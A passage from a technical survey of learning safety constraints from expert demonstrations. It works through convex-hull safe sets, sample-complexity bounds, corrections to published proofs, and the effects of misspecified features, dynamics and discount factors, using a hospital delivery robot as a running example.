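Safety does not require good experts, but the quality of the learned policy depends on who the experts are. Lindner and colleagues measure this quality by policy regret, which is the reward of the best safe policy minus that of the best policy in the learner's safe set. Under the weights (0.8, −0.2), the regret is zero because C is the best safe policy. Under (0.2, −0.8), the detour earns 1, but the best policy the learner can certify as safe is B, which earns 0.24, so the regret is 0.76.

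Their first convergence theorem assumes that every reward is a weighted sum of the features, that every expert is exactly optimal within the limits, and that the experts' rewards and the new task's reward come independently from the same distribution. An expert with a linear reward can then always find an optimal policy at a corner of the true safe region. If an earlier expert has shown the learner the best corner for the new task, the regret is zero. If not, the learner may lose something. With P(v) for the probability that a random reward leads to corner v, the probability of any regret after k experts is at most

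Σ P(v)(1 − P(v))ᵏ

summed over all corners. Each term is the chance that the new task needs corner v and none of the experts showed it. To keep the total below δ with N corners, it is enough to keep each term below δ/N. Corners with P(v) below δ/N satisfy this automatically, because they rarely matter. For the others, Lindner and colleagues show that it is enough to have

k ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − δ/N)

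With 10 corners and δ = 0.1, this gives log(0.01)/log(0.99) ≈ 458.2, or 459 experts.

A tighter bound than the paper's on the same sum considerably reduces the number of experts needed. The function P(1 − P)ᵏ is largest at P = 1/(k+1), where it is less than 1/(ek), with e ≈ 2.718. The sum is therefore below N/(ek), and 37 experts are enough.

The number of corners can be a greater obstacle. Lindner and colleagues say it is typically of the order n^⌊d/2⌋ for n constraints and d features. This count is right only if n includes the limits on what the agent can physically do as well as the safety limits. The robot has one safety limit and two features, but its safe region has four corners because its other three sides mark what the robot can achieve. A region in 10 dimensions with 20 flat sides can have as many as 4,004 corners, and the paper's formula would then require about 424,000 experts.

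A footnote in the paper describes an exception in which an expert's reward is the same along a whole edge of the safe region. The expert may then always choose a point in the middle of that edge, so the learner never sees the corners at its ends. A small amount of randomness in the experts' rewards prevents this.

### Experts who make mistakes

The second theorem allows experts to be imperfect. It assumes that they choose among safe policies at random, with probability proportional to exp(βG(π)), where G(π) is the expert's expected reward. As with c in Brown and Niekum's model, a larger β means a more skilled expert. The number of experts is now

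k ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − exp(−βd/(1−γ)))

For β = 1, d = 2 and γ = 0.9, the exponential is e⁻²⁰ ≈ 2.1 × 10⁻⁹. With 10 corners and δ = 0.1, the formula requires about 2.2 billion experts. The last line of the supporting lemma has d² instead of d, which would raise this to about 10¹⁸, but the rest of the proof supports d. Rewards of at most 1 per step cannot add up to more than 1/(1−γ), and using that limit removes d from the exponent and lowers the requirement to about 101,000 experts.

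None of these numbers is reliable, however, because the proof confuses a density with a probability. The experts choose from a continuous range of policies, so the lemma can at best give a lower bound on the density at each safe policy, and even this bound leaves out the size of the range. The theorem's proof then uses the bound as the probability that an expert is exactly at a given corner. Under a continuous distribution, that probability is zero. If the new task has a single best point at a corner, any finite number of experts will almost surely miss it and leave some regret. The theorem's claim that the probability of any regret falls below δ is therefore false in this setting.

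Its other claim, that the expected regret tends to zero, can still be justified. Every neighbourhood of a corner has a positive probability, so some experts will eventually come as close to each corner as we like. For the robot, suppose that β = 1 and every expert has the same weights as the new task, so the density over the safe region is proportional to exp(0.8p − 0.2c). A single expert then has about a 0.72% chance of earning within 0.1 of the best safe reward. With 319 experts, the probability that at least one does so reaches 90%, which is a much weaker result than zero regret but requires far fewer experts.

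If there were only M safe policies to choose from, each would have a nonzero probability, and the argument would work after dividing the lower bound by M. But those policies would have to include every corner of the safe set, so M could be enormous.

Curiously, the formula also requires more experts as they become more skilled. It does not rely on the experts having different goals, so it can guarantee that the learner sees a corner only through some expert ending up there by mistake. The theorem for optimal experts avoids this by relying on the variety of their rewards.

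### Which policies must be unsafe

If the experts are optimal, their choices also give the learner evidence about what is forbidden. An expert who stops short of a better policy presumably had a reason. Lindner and colleagues turn this into a set of policies that are certain to be unsafe. For each expert i, it contains every point x that satisfies

x − μᵢ = Σ αⱼ(μᵢ − μⱼ), summed over the other experts j, with every αⱼ > 0

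These points lie on the far side of expert i from the others. Whatever its reward weights w, expert i must value its own policy at least as much as any other expert's, so w·(μᵢ − μⱼ) ≥ 0 for every j. Multiplying the equation by w shows that x earns at least as much as expert i, and more if expert i does better than one of the others, so expert i would have chosen x if it were safe.

The argument assumes that the experts are exactly optimal, that rewards are linear in the features, and that each expert's reward gives different values to at least two of the experts' policies. The last assumption excludes trivial cases, such as an expert whose reward is zero everywhere, because the learner could learn nothing from that expert's choices. Under these assumptions, Lindner and colleagues prove that the set contains only unsafe policies and that no larger set is guaranteed to do so. Policies in neither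 this set nor the safe set remain uncertain, and Lindner and colleagues suggest using them to decide which demonstrations to request next.

Experts A, B and C show what happens when the optimality assumption is wrong. The detour at (5, 0) satisfies the equation for expert A, with α ≈ 1.43 for B and α ≈ 6.71 for C. A learner that treated all three experts as optimal would wrongly conclude that the detour is forbidden, because A would otherwise have taken it. The detour never enters the corridor, and A drove suboptimally. The safe set avoids this error because it doesn't depend on the experts' skill.

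Even with optimal experts, the unsafe set can be small. Suppose four experts are at the four corners of the robot's safe region, each optimal for its own reward. The safe set is then complete, but the unsafe set contains nothing the robot can do. The learner can't rule out hurrying at (9, 4), because each of the four experts could still be optimal if hurrying were allowed.

With a fifth expert at (6, 2), in the middle of the edge where the limit applies, the unsafe set would include every point with a corridor time above 2. But this expert would have to care only about spending as much time in the corridor as possible, because any other preference would move it towards an end of the edge.

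Kim and colleagues give a related condition for identifying a single linear cost exactly. With one feature per state-action pair, the learner needs as many experts as there are pairs. Every expert must be optimal and exactly at the limit, none can be a mixture of the others, and all must be strictly inside the region of achievable behaviour. The last requirement prevents the learner from mistaking a physical limit for a safety rule. For example, expert C and the detour lie on a line that marks the most progress the robot can make for a given corridor time, so the learner can't infer the limit of 2 from that line.

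They describe these assumptions as quite strong, and the earlier Lagrange multiplier argument suggests that they are even stronger. An optimal expert also maximises its reward minus a multiplier times the cost, with no limit imposed. If the expert is strictly inside the achievable region, this combined reward must be the same for every policy, since otherwise a small change would improve it. The expert's reward is then a multiple of the cost, apart from terms that no policy can affect. To identify the rule exactly in this way, the learner would need to watch many experts who are all rewarded for what the rule limits.

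### What known rewards add

Kim and colleagues consider exact identification unrealistic and aim for a good policy instead. Their learner knows the reward for each demonstrated task and a class of possible costs that contains the true one. It learns through a game between two players. The first proposes the cost that most penalises the learner's policies relative to the expert's. The second finds the highest-reward policy whose expected cost under that proposal is no higher than the expert's. In effect, the game searches for a cost that explains why the expert passed up a higher reward.

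For a single task, at least one cost found in this game provably leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert. That policy's true cost exceeds the expert's by at most an error that shrinks with more rounds. The learner can therefore leave the experts' hull and still have a bound on its cost. If the robot's possible costs all had non-negative weights, it could discover the detour even if no expert had demonstrated it.

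To handle new tasks, their method looks for one cost function that fits experts on many tasks. The weight on that cost can vary between tasks, so the impossibility result for a shared penalty does not apply. In a simulated maze with walls that the agent could pass through at a cost, a learner trained on one task inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. A learner trained on all ten approximately recovered the real maze.

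The guarantee for new tasks also requires enough training tasks drawn from the same distribution, and bounds the excess cost only on average over that distribution. A robot could therefore far exceed the experts' cost on a rare delivery if it stayed well below that cost on most others. CoCoRL's certificate holds for each task individually, including tasks chosen to make the robot fail.

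## How many demonstrations does a certificate need?

CoCoRL's certificate, like the earlier matching bound, assumes that each expert's feature expectations are known. In practice, the learner can only estimate them by averaging recorded runs, and the estimate can be wrong. The robot calculations below and the uncited derivations are not in the papers.

### Estimating one expert's cost

Suppose that the runs are independent and that each gives a number between 0 and R. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average of N runs is too high by ε or more:

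P(average − true mean ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2Nε²/R²)

Only overestimates of a cost are dangerous. If expert C's true corridor time is 2 but the recorded runs average 2.3, the estimated hull extends to 2.3, and the learner may have a corridor time of up to 2.3. An underestimate makes the learner more cautious than necessary.

When each step costs between 0 and 1, a run can't cost more than R = 1/(1−γ). For one expert and one cost, the chance of an overestimate is therefore at most δ if

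N ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2ε²(1−γ)²)

With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, this gives 1,665 runs. With k experts and n limits, any of nk estimates could be too high by more than ε. Allowing each a δ/(nk) chance of this error keeps the chance of any such error at or below δ, so ln(1/δ) becomes ln(nk/δ). For the robot, with three experts and one limit, the requirement rises to 2,275 runs per expert. If every estimate is too high by at most ε, so is any weighted average of them, and every policy in the estimated hull therefore exceeds the threshold by at most ε.

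The number is this large mainly because Hoeffding's inequality allows for an expert whose runs have a corridor time of either 0 or 10. 205 runs per expert are enough if the robot's rounds are so short that no run can have a corridor time above 3. But the designer has to know this limit from the robot's schedule or construction, since the recordings could easily miss a rare long run. A discount factor of 0.99 would multiply the required number of runs by 100 for the same ε.

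### Abbeel and Ng's bound

Abbeel and Ng prove a similar result for matching a single expert. With d features, the learned policy earns at least the expert's reward minus ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

N ≥ 2d/(ε(1−γ))² · ln(2d/δ)

For the robot, this is about 19,500 runs, nearly twelve times the 1,665 needed for one cost. Reserving half of ε for the imperfect match multiplies the number by four. Covering every allowed reward requires each feature to be accurate to within ε/(2√d), which doubles the result. The rest of the difference comes from allowing for errors in both directions on both features.

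The factor of d outside the logarithm is avoidable. The absolute values of the reward weights add up to at most 1, so the error in the reward can't exceed the largest error on any one feature. A learner that measures its match in the same way, by the largest difference on any feature, needs only 2/(ε(1−γ))² · ln(2d/δ) runs:

| Features | Abbeel and Ng | Without the factor of d |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19,500 | 9,700 |
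| 15 | 213,000 | 14,200 |
| 100 | 1,843,000 | 18,400 |

Experiments can succeed with far less data than the guarantees require. On Abbeel and Ng's 128 by 128 grid, which had 64 features, their theorem would require about 400,000 runs to guarantee an error of at most 5% of the largest possible reward. Their algorithm needed only a few runs, and even fewer when they specified which features carried any reward. However, they measured average performance on randomly generated rewards, whereas the theorem has to hold for the worst-case reward and expert.

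### Checking the bound for the safe set

Theorem 5 in Lindner and colleagues' paper gives the number of runs per expert that should keep the excess cost of policies in the estimated safe set to at most ε, with probability above 1 − δ:

N > d ln(nk/δ) / (2ε²(1−γ))

For the robot, this gives 455 runs, a fifth of the 2,275 that Hoeffding's inequality requires. The difference comes from a mistake in the proof.

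The proof uses McDiarmid's inequality, which requires squaring the amount each run can change the estimate and adding up the squares. Lindner and colleagues bound each amount by d/(N(1−γ)), so the sum of the N squares is at most d²/(N(1−γ)²), but the proof uses a single unsquared d/(N(1−γ)) instead. Correcting this alone would raise the robot's requirement to 9,099 runs. But the lemma also assumes that each step's cost is between 0 and 1, so a run's total cost is at most 1/(1−γ) and the factor of d² is unnecessary. Removing that factor reduces the requirement to ln(nk/δ)/(2ε²(1−γ)²), or 2,275 runs.

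The printed theorem is false. Suppose all three experts spend the whole run in the corridor with probability 0.2 and otherwise stay out of it, making no progress in either case. Each expert's expected corridor time is then exactly 2. With 455 runs, an expert's estimate exceeds 2.3 about 5.9% of the time, so at least one of the three estimates does so about 17% of the time. A learner that picks the policy with the most corridor time in the estimated hull would then exceed the limit by more than 0.3, which should happen at most 5% of the time under the theorem.

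The printed number is d(1−γ) times the corrected one, so it is still large enough when the number of features, d, is at least 1/(1−γ), which is ten at γ = 0.9 and a hundred at γ = 0.99. Lindner and colleagues' two convergence theorems for estimated feature expectations rely on the same lemma, so they need the same correction. Their broader conclusion, that the excess cost shrinks to zero as the experts supply more runs, still holds.

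### When the number of limits is unknown

Even the corrected formula contains n, the number of limits, which CoCoRL does not assume the learner knows. Overestimating n adds few runs because n appears only inside the logarithm. A designer who allowed for 1,000 limits on the robot would need 6,113 runs per expert.

A bound over features avoids the guess. Suppose the learner estimates each of the d features for each of the k experts to within τ. If the absolute values of a cost's weights add up to at most W, the error in that cost is at most Wτ, and this holds for every such cost at once. Setting τ = ε/W and applying Hoeffding's inequality in both directions gives

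N ≥ W² ln(2dk/δ) / (2ε²(1−γ)²)

For the robot, with W = 1, this is 3,045 runs per expert, about a third more than for a single limit. That many runs would cover any number of limits, including ones chosen after seeing the data.

With one feature for every state-action pair, W can be as large as the number of pairs D, and the bound becomes very loose. A better one uses the fact that the worst error always occurs for a cost that is 1 at some pairs and 0 at the others. There are 2ᴰ such costs, so it is enough to have

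N ≥ (D ln 2 + ln(k/δ)) / (2ε²(1−γ)²)

A 10 by 10 grid with four actions would need about 156,000 demonstrations from each of three experts, and a 128 by 128 grid would need about 25 million. Using a few features requires far fewer demonstrations, provided those features determine the costs.

### Shrinking the safe set

All these bounds allow an excess of up to ε. To guarantee exact safety with high probability, Lindner and colleagues suggest replacing the ordinary hull with a guaranteed hull. The learner draws a confidence region around each expert's estimated feature expectations, large enough that all the regions probably contain their true values. It then keeps only the points that would be in the experts' hull for every possible set of true values in those regions.

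Lindner and colleagues warn that this can take a lot of computation. Efficient algorithms exist for two or three dimensions. When the regions are boxes, a method from computational geometry intersects many ordinary hulls built from the boxes' corners. Each box has 2ᵈ corners in d dimensions, so with 20 features it has over a million.

There is a shortcut if every expert supplies the same number of runs, because Hoeffding's inequality then gives every expert a box of the same size. A point is in the guaranteed hull exactly when a box of that size centred on the point fits inside the ordinary hull of the estimates. To see why the box must fit, suppose all the estimates were wrong by the same amount in the same direction. The true hull would then be a shifted copy of the estimated one, and the point must lie in every such copy. Conversely, if the box fits, then in any direction at least one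 estimate lies far enough beyond the point that its error can't bring it back past the point. No flat boundary can therefore separate the point from all the experts' true values. The learner can compute the ordinary hull once and move each facet inwards, replacing a·x ≤ b with

a·x ≤ b − τ(|a₁| + … + |a_d|)

where τ is half the width of the box. It still has to find the facets, which is itself impractical with many features.

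The shortcut also shows why the guaranteed hull is so often empty. A full-dimensional box can't fit inside a flat hull, so the learner needs at least d + 1 experts, however many runs each provides. Even with that many experts, the hull may be too thin to hold the box. The triangle formed by A, B and C can hold it only if τ is at most 0.051, which takes about 103,000 runs per expert. With fewer runs, the guaranteed hull is empty even if the estimates are exactly right.

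More varied experts make a large difference. With four experts at the corners of the robot's safe region, about 3,200 runs each would give τ = 0.3. If the estimates were accurate, the guaranteed hull would cover 41% of the region. Under the weights (0.8, −0.2), the best policy in the hull would earn 4.54, compared with 5.2 for the best safe policy.

Knowing that no cost has a negative weight helps even more, because the learner can then subtract 0.3 from each of C's estimated feature expectations and accept any policy that is no higher than these reduced values on either feature. With 2,050 runs from C alone, averaging (7, 2), it could certify every policy with progress of at most 6.7 and corridor time of at most 1.7. This certificate gives exact safety in expectation with 95% confidence.

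An expert often supplies only one run. Lindner and colleagues note that exact safety may then require a further assumption, such as a deterministic environment or the safety of every individual run. If both the environment and the expert's policy are deterministic, the policy's feature expectations can be computed exactly from one run. If every run's discounted cost is within the threshold, the learner can treat each run as a separate expert, and the hull of the runs is safe without any allowance for sampling error.

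### Rare failures

If an expert fails on a proportion p of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in N independent runs is (1−p)ᴺ, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 3/N. After 300 runs without a failure, a failure rate of about 1% is therefore still plausible at 95% confidence. After 2,275 such runs, enough to estimate the robot's corridor time, a rate of about 0.13% is still plausible.

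If no run fails, however, the learner needs only about 3,000 runs to show that failures occur on fewer than one run in a thousand, whereas Hoeffding's inequality with ε = 0.001 would require about 1.5 million. After a single failure, the learner would need more runs to support the same claim.

In Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, the "nice" driver had no collisions in two minutes. If collisions happen independently and at a constant rate, that record is compatible with a rate of up to 1.5 per minute. The driver was trying to avoid other cars, which is a better reason to expect a low rate than the recording. A clean record proves nothing about the expert if someone removed the failures from the data.

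The same argument applies to states missing from the recordings. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) bounds the chance that N runs miss at least one of the states an expert can reach. The bound is the number of reachable states times (1−q)ᴺ, where q is the probability that a run visits the rarest of them. With 100 reachable states and q = 1%, 757 runs reduce the chance to at most 5%. If q is 0.01%, it takes about 76,000 runs. The learner can't calculate q from its recordings, because the rarest states are the most likely to be missing.

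The safe-set certificate assumes that the experts are safe, which people often judge from a record without violations. If the building's limit is one entry to an operating theatre per 10,000 runs, it would take about 30,000 runs without an entry to confirm that a single expert stays within it. A lock on the theatre door would be a more practical basis for assuming that the experts are safe.

### How many samples reward learning needs

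Research on the sample complexity of inverse reinforcement learning mostly measures success by the reward or the distribution of behaviour, with no limit on cost, and papers differ in what they count as a sample. In *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Komanduru and Honorio assume that the learner knows the expert's policy and must estimate the transition probabilities. The number of samples needed grows logarithmically with the number of states and actions, but in proportion to 1/β², where β measures how much better the expert's actions are than the alternatives under a suitable reward. If no reward makes the expert's actions strictly better, β is zero and no finite number of samples is enough. Their experts are deterministic, but such ties are unavoidable for an expert who must randomise to stay within a cost limit, as in the coin-flip example.

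To recover every reward that fits an expert, a learner may need at least as many observations of the expert as there are states. *Reward Compatibility* proves this with a one-step problem in which one feature marks action 1. Any non-negative weight on the feature fits if the expert takes action 1 in every state, but only a weight of zero fits if the expert takes action 2 in just one state. The learner therefore has to check every state, which is impossible when there are infinitely many.

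The paper solves this by grading each reward by how far the expert falls short of the best policy under it. In suitably linear environments, the number of samples needed to learn the transitions then no longer depends on the number of states. But this measure can accept an unsafe reward. If the expert makes an exception in one of 1,000 equally likely starting states, a weight of 1 leaves the expert only 0.001 short of the best policy, so a learner that tolerates an error of 0.01 would accept this reward. If the expert made the exception because action 1 was dangerous in that state, a learner optimising the accepted reward would take the dangerous action.

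*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves an error bound that shrinks like 1/N in the number of demonstrations N, whereas earlier bounds shrank like 1/√N. The result applies to experts who maximise a reward plus an entropy bonus, when the reward is linear in known features. Error is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's and the learner's distributions over whole runs, which is zero when the two are identical. The paper also proves that, up to logarithmic factors, no method can estimate the reward weights faster when transitions are deterministic and the expert fits the model. In that setting, large-sample theory puts the average divergence at about d/(2N) for d features, or 0.001 for two features and 1,000 demonstrations.

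If no run can cost more than R, a divergence of D bounds the difference in expected cost by R√(D/2), which is 0.22 for R = 10 and D = 0.001. Because of the square root, this bound shrinks like 1/√N when D shrinks like 1/N. Halving it therefore takes four times as many runs, as with Hoeffding's inequality.

The faster rate does help when failures are rare. If the expert fails with probability q, the learner's failure probability is at most (√q + √D)². If the expert fails once in 10,000 runs and the divergence D is 0.001, the bound is 0.17%. As long as D is much larger than q, doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves the bound.

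These results depend on the model of the expert, including features that can express the effect of any safety limit. Hoeffding's inequality needs only independent runs and a bound on the cost of each. Random transitions can also slow the method down, and nobody yet knows whether an efficient algorithm can achieve the best possible rate with them. Inferring a reward also doesn't always reduce the number of demonstrations needed. The paper notes that behaviour cloning has the same 1/N rate when a simple class of policies contains the expert's, so inverse reinforcement learning helps mainly when the expert's reward is simpler to describe than its policy.

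## What if the features, the dynamics or the averages hide the danger?

Unlimited demonstrations would remove the sampling error, but the certificates would still depend on three assumptions. The cost must be a weighted sum of the features, the learner must be able to compute its own policy's feature expectations, and the harm must be something that an average can measure. (The robot calculations and uncited derivations in this section are again not in the papers.)

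### Costs that the features miss

Suppose the true cost of a state is b·φ(s) + e(s), where the unexplained part e(s) is never larger than η in either direction. Over a whole run, this part adds or subtracts at most η/(1−γ). In the worst case, it lowers the expert's cost by that amount and raises the learner's by the same amount, so

J(π) − J(π_E) ≤ Bε + 2η/(1−γ)

With η = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 10, while the maximum cost of any policy is about 100. At the robot's discount factor of 0.9, the term is 1, which is half the threshold. More demonstrations reduce ε but leave this term unchanged. Policies in a safe set have the same extra term, because any expert's cost as computed from the features may be higher or lower than its true cost.

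Abbeel and Ng allow for a reward that the features don't fully capture and describe the resulting loss as a "graceful degradation", proportional to the largest residual. By the argument above, however, the constant of proportionality can reach 2/(1−γ), which is 200 at γ = 0.99.

The residual is large when the features omit what makes a state dangerous. Suppose a step in the corridor has a cost of 1 if a patient is there and 0 if not. The features record only that the robot is in the corridor, so the best weight is 0.5 and η is 0.5. Expert A watches a camera feed and drives in only when the corridor is empty, at a cost of 0. A robot without the feed can match A's corridor time of 1.5 exactly but meet a patient at every step, at a cost of 1.5.

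*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of gap in the records. If a clinician saw something that the hospital's data leave out, a sensible decision can look like a mistake and the learned reward can be misleading. The paper's method looks for the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions appear optimal. If expert A's detours and entries make sense only after such changes, the designer has reason to suspect that the drivers could see something the robot can't.

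For any cost function, the expected cost of a mixture of the experts' own policies is the average of theirs, even if the features are wrong, provided the robot has the observations that the experts used. The linearity assumption is needed when the learner does something new, such as watering plants in the lobby, and the only evidence that the new policy is safe is that its feature expectations lie in the hull.

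### Letting an opponent choose the features

A designer who doesn't trust a short list of features can match the expert on a larger class of functions. Swamy (2021), in *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning*, describes many imitation methods as a game between a learner and a discriminator, which picks the function f on which the learner and the expert differ most:

min over π of max over f of E_π[f(s, a)] − E_π_E[f(s, a)]

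If the true cost is one of the functions f that the discriminator can pick, the learner's excess cost is at most the value of the maximum. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm is the case where f must be a weighted sum of known features. If f can be any function between 0 and 1, the learner has to visit every state-action pair as often as the expert does. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) uses a neural network as the discriminator and falls between these two cases.

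The choice of functions can decide whether a car hits a tree. Suppose an expert swerves left around the tree half the time and right the other half. Swamy points out that a learner that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of difference, may steer between the two and hit the tree. Feature matching has the same weakness if the only feature is the steering angle, which averages zero both for the expert and for a car that never turns. DAgger is a training method that asks the expert to label the situations the learner gets into. In a simulated forest, a drone trained with DAgger averaged the expert's answers and flew into the first tree it saw. A drone trained with a version that used an adversarially chosen measure learned to swerve.

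The more functions the discriminator can choose from, the more data the guarantee needs. The earlier Hoeffding bound for several limits applies if each of these functions counts as a possible limit. With the robot's usual numbers (γ = 0.9, ε = 0.3, δ = 0.05), a million candidate cost functions need about 9,300 runs from a single expert. For a small network with 10,000 weights, each stored in 32 bits, the same bound gives 123 million runs. This is a crude upper limit, since many of the functions the network can represent are nearly identical, but nobody should expect a few hundred demonstrations to certify a whole network.

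The certificate also requires the true maximum over f, but training may find a function that separates the learner from the expert less well than the best one does. A discriminator's failure to distinguish the robot from expert A is therefore weaker evidence than Abbeel and Ng's stopping test, which solves the maximisation exactly.

The learner must also be able to act in the environment or an accurate simulator. Without that access, it can only fit the expert's actions in the states the expert visited. Swamy reports that its worst-case loss then grows with the square of the run's length, whereas the loss grows linearly for methods that can try out their policies. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.001 per step over 100 steps allows a loss of 10 without access and 0.1 with it.

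### Experts whom the robot cannot copy

In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Paul Christiano compares Abbeel and Ng's algorithm with plain imitation. He reads the weights in each round as a classifier that separates the human from every policy the learner has found so far. The learner then searches for a policy that the classifier classifies as the human. On this reading, the method is a form of mimicry, which can never do better than the expert and reproduces "every linearly measurable quirk" of the demonstration. But the example of the patient in the corridor shows that a quirk the features don't measure, such as checking a camera before entering, can disappear from the copy.

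Christiano is most interested in learners that can't fully reproduce what the human does. In his example, a human playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learner can't do. The classifier may then learn that anyone who collects a star is human, and a learner trained to chase stars may end up with very few points.

The same thing can make a robot unsafe. Suppose a human courier achieves progress of 8 with a corridor time of 1.8, within the limit of 2. The robot's closest match, from mixing its parked, detour and hurrying policies, has progress of 7.4 and a corridor time of 2.4, which is over the limit. Abbeel and Ng's gap t never falls below 0.85, so the bound correctly provides no certificate, but a designer who used the closest match anyway would have an unsafe robot.

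Christiano suggests that the human inspect the classifier and change the demonstration until the learner can match it. The courier could slow down to (6.8, 1.8), which the robot can match exactly by hurrying on 45% of runs and taking the detour on the rest. This works as a safety measure only if the courier stays within the limit while adjusting.

### Moving to a new environment

Each vector x in a safe set satisfies b·x ≤ ξ for every true cost. The transition probabilities don't appear in that inequality. Suppose the robot moves to a building with a different floor, while the features, the discount factor, the cost of each state and the thresholds stay the same. If a policy's feature expectations, recomputed for the new floor, lie in the old hull, the policy is safe there.

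Copied actions have no such protection. Suppose an expert enters the corridor at the start of every run and has a 50% chance of getting out at each step. The expected corridor time is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.82, within the limit of 2. On a slippery floor, the same actions have only a 25% chance of success per step, and the corridor time rises to 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.75) ≈ 3.08. A solver that accounted for the slippery floor could keep corridor time at 1.82 by entering on only 59% of runs. In simulations by Lindner and colleagues, copied policies also became unsafe after the dynamics changed, while policies from the safe set remained safe.

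In the new building, there may be no policy whose feature expectations lie in the old hull, because the hull limits progress as well as corridor time. This is almost certain with one feature for every state-action pair. The expected discounted visits to a state must equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from other states. Mixtures of the experts' visits satisfy that equation for the old floor but will usually violate it for the new one. The certificate is then still valid, but no policy in the new building can qualify for it. A few well-chosen features transfer better but introduce the residual η.

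Whether the costs stay fixed depends on what they describe. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of a speed limit, which is the same for every vehicle. In its experiments, constraints learned from Ant, a simulated legged robot, let both a different robot and an Ant with two disabled legs reach expert-level performance. With constraints from two baseline methods, both earned less reward than agents that ignored the constraints. A rule about following distance, however, depends on the vehicle's brakes. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue et al., 2025) investigates when a constraint learned in one environment still gives nearly optimal results in another.

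Rewards transfer less predictably than one might hope. Villin and colleagues gave each method 100 demonstrations and then measured its largest loss of reward over 1,000 unseen sets of dynamics. They did this once with training environments that all differed from each other to a similar degree and once with a more uneven collection:

| Method | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
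| Reward learned from actively chosen environments | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Actions copied from one environment | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Reward learned from one environment | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| GAIL, one environment | 0.27 | 0.96 |

Learning a reward in one environment worked slightly less well than copying actions, despite the usual argument that rewards generalise better. GAIL came last, which fits Christiano's view of the discriminator as a classifier. These figures do not measure a safety cost.

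### Learning the dynamics

To recompute feature expectations, the learner needs transition probabilities, which it often has to estimate. Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, state a bound on the damage from a wrong model. Let v be the largest variational distance between the true and estimated next-state distributions (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) over a set of well-modelled state-action pairs, and let q be the probability that a run leaves that set. For a cost of at most 1 per step over H steps, their Simulation Lemma gives

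|true cost − cost in the model| ≤ H²v + Hq

For a robot run of 44 steps and v = 0.001, the first term is 1.94, nearly the whole corridor limit. For a discounted cost, the same kind of argument gives a much smaller bound of γv/(1−γ)² + q/(1−γ), or 90v + 10q for the robot. With v = 0.001 and q = 0.01, the error is at most 0.19, so the designer could set the solver's limit on corridor time to 1.81. The proof also holds with the model and the real system swapped, so the designer can calculate q in the model before the robot moves.

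Measuring v that precisely takes a lot of data. If each action can lead to any of five next states, Hoeffding's inequality gives a requirement of about 3.2 million observations of a state-action pair to establish v = 0.001 with 95% confidence. Careful experts also avoid dangerous places and so leave them unrecorded, which means the model is likely to be worst where a mistake would do the most harm. A cautious designer can cap q, or assume the highest possible cost from the moment a run leaves the well-modelled set.

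Abbeel and Ng use the lemma to show that a learner with a teacher doesn't have to explore deliberately. They assume a known reward and proceed as follows:

1. Record the teacher's runs and estimate both the teacher's average reward and the dynamics.
2. Find a nearly optimal policy for the estimated dynamics.
3. Try it on the real system.
4. Stop if it does about as well as the teacher. Otherwise, add the new runs to the data and return to step 2.

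With high probability, the final policy earns at least the teacher's reward minus a chosen α, after a number of rounds that is polynomial in 1/α, the length of a run and the size of the problem. In the proof, the model is accurate wherever the teacher often goes, so it gives a correct estimate of the teacher's reward, and the new policy must score at least as well in the model. If the new policy then does much worse in reality, it must have visited places where the model is wrong, and the data from those places improve the model. Such failures can happen only a limited number of times.

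They had a practical reason to avoid exploration. Their autonomous helicopter first crashed while a human pilot was flying it manually to explore its limits. The pilot moved the sticks so violently that the rotor head came apart in mid-air. None of the dozens of policies designed only to fly well had jerked the helicopter that way.

The theorem doesn't guarantee safety during the trials. Each failed round runs a policy worse than the teacher's on the real system. The argument extends to cost limits if the learner always picks a policy that meets them in its current model, with a small allowance so that the teacher's policy qualifies. Any policy that clearly exceeds a limit in reality must then have visited states that are badly modelled, so the number of such policies is bounded. The bound isn't zero, however, and a single violation may destroy a helicopter.

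Learning the dynamics and building the safe set also require different demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng note that even bad demonstrations help to learn the dynamics if they visit the parts of the state space that a good policy uses. Such demonstrations should be used to fit the dynamics model, but adding them to the safe set as another expert would invalidate the set's certificate.

### Small errors that ruin an inferred reward

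An error in the dynamics shifts a matching policy's cost by a bounded amount, but inferred rewards can be far more sensitive to errors. Every inverse reinforcement learning algorithm relies on a behavioural model, a rule specifying which policy an expert with a given reward would follow. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analysed which errors the standard models tolerate. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) then measured how wrong the inferred reward can become, using a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order, and at 0.5 the rewards are close to unrelated.

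They prove that if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, no error bound below 0.5 is possible. This is because potential shaping cancels out over a run only at the discount factor it was built for. Suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.91 when the true one is 0.90. A reward that adds 0.91 × 1,000 for entering the crash state and subtracts 1,000 one step later fits the demonstrations perfectly at 0.91. At 0.90, it leaves a bonus of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for every crash.

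The same result holds for transition probabilities. Suppose the learner's model gives an action a 10% chance of making the robot slip. A reward of 900 for slipping and −100 for not slipping then averages zero, so the demonstrations can't rule it out. If the robot really slips 11% of the time, the action earns 10 on average.

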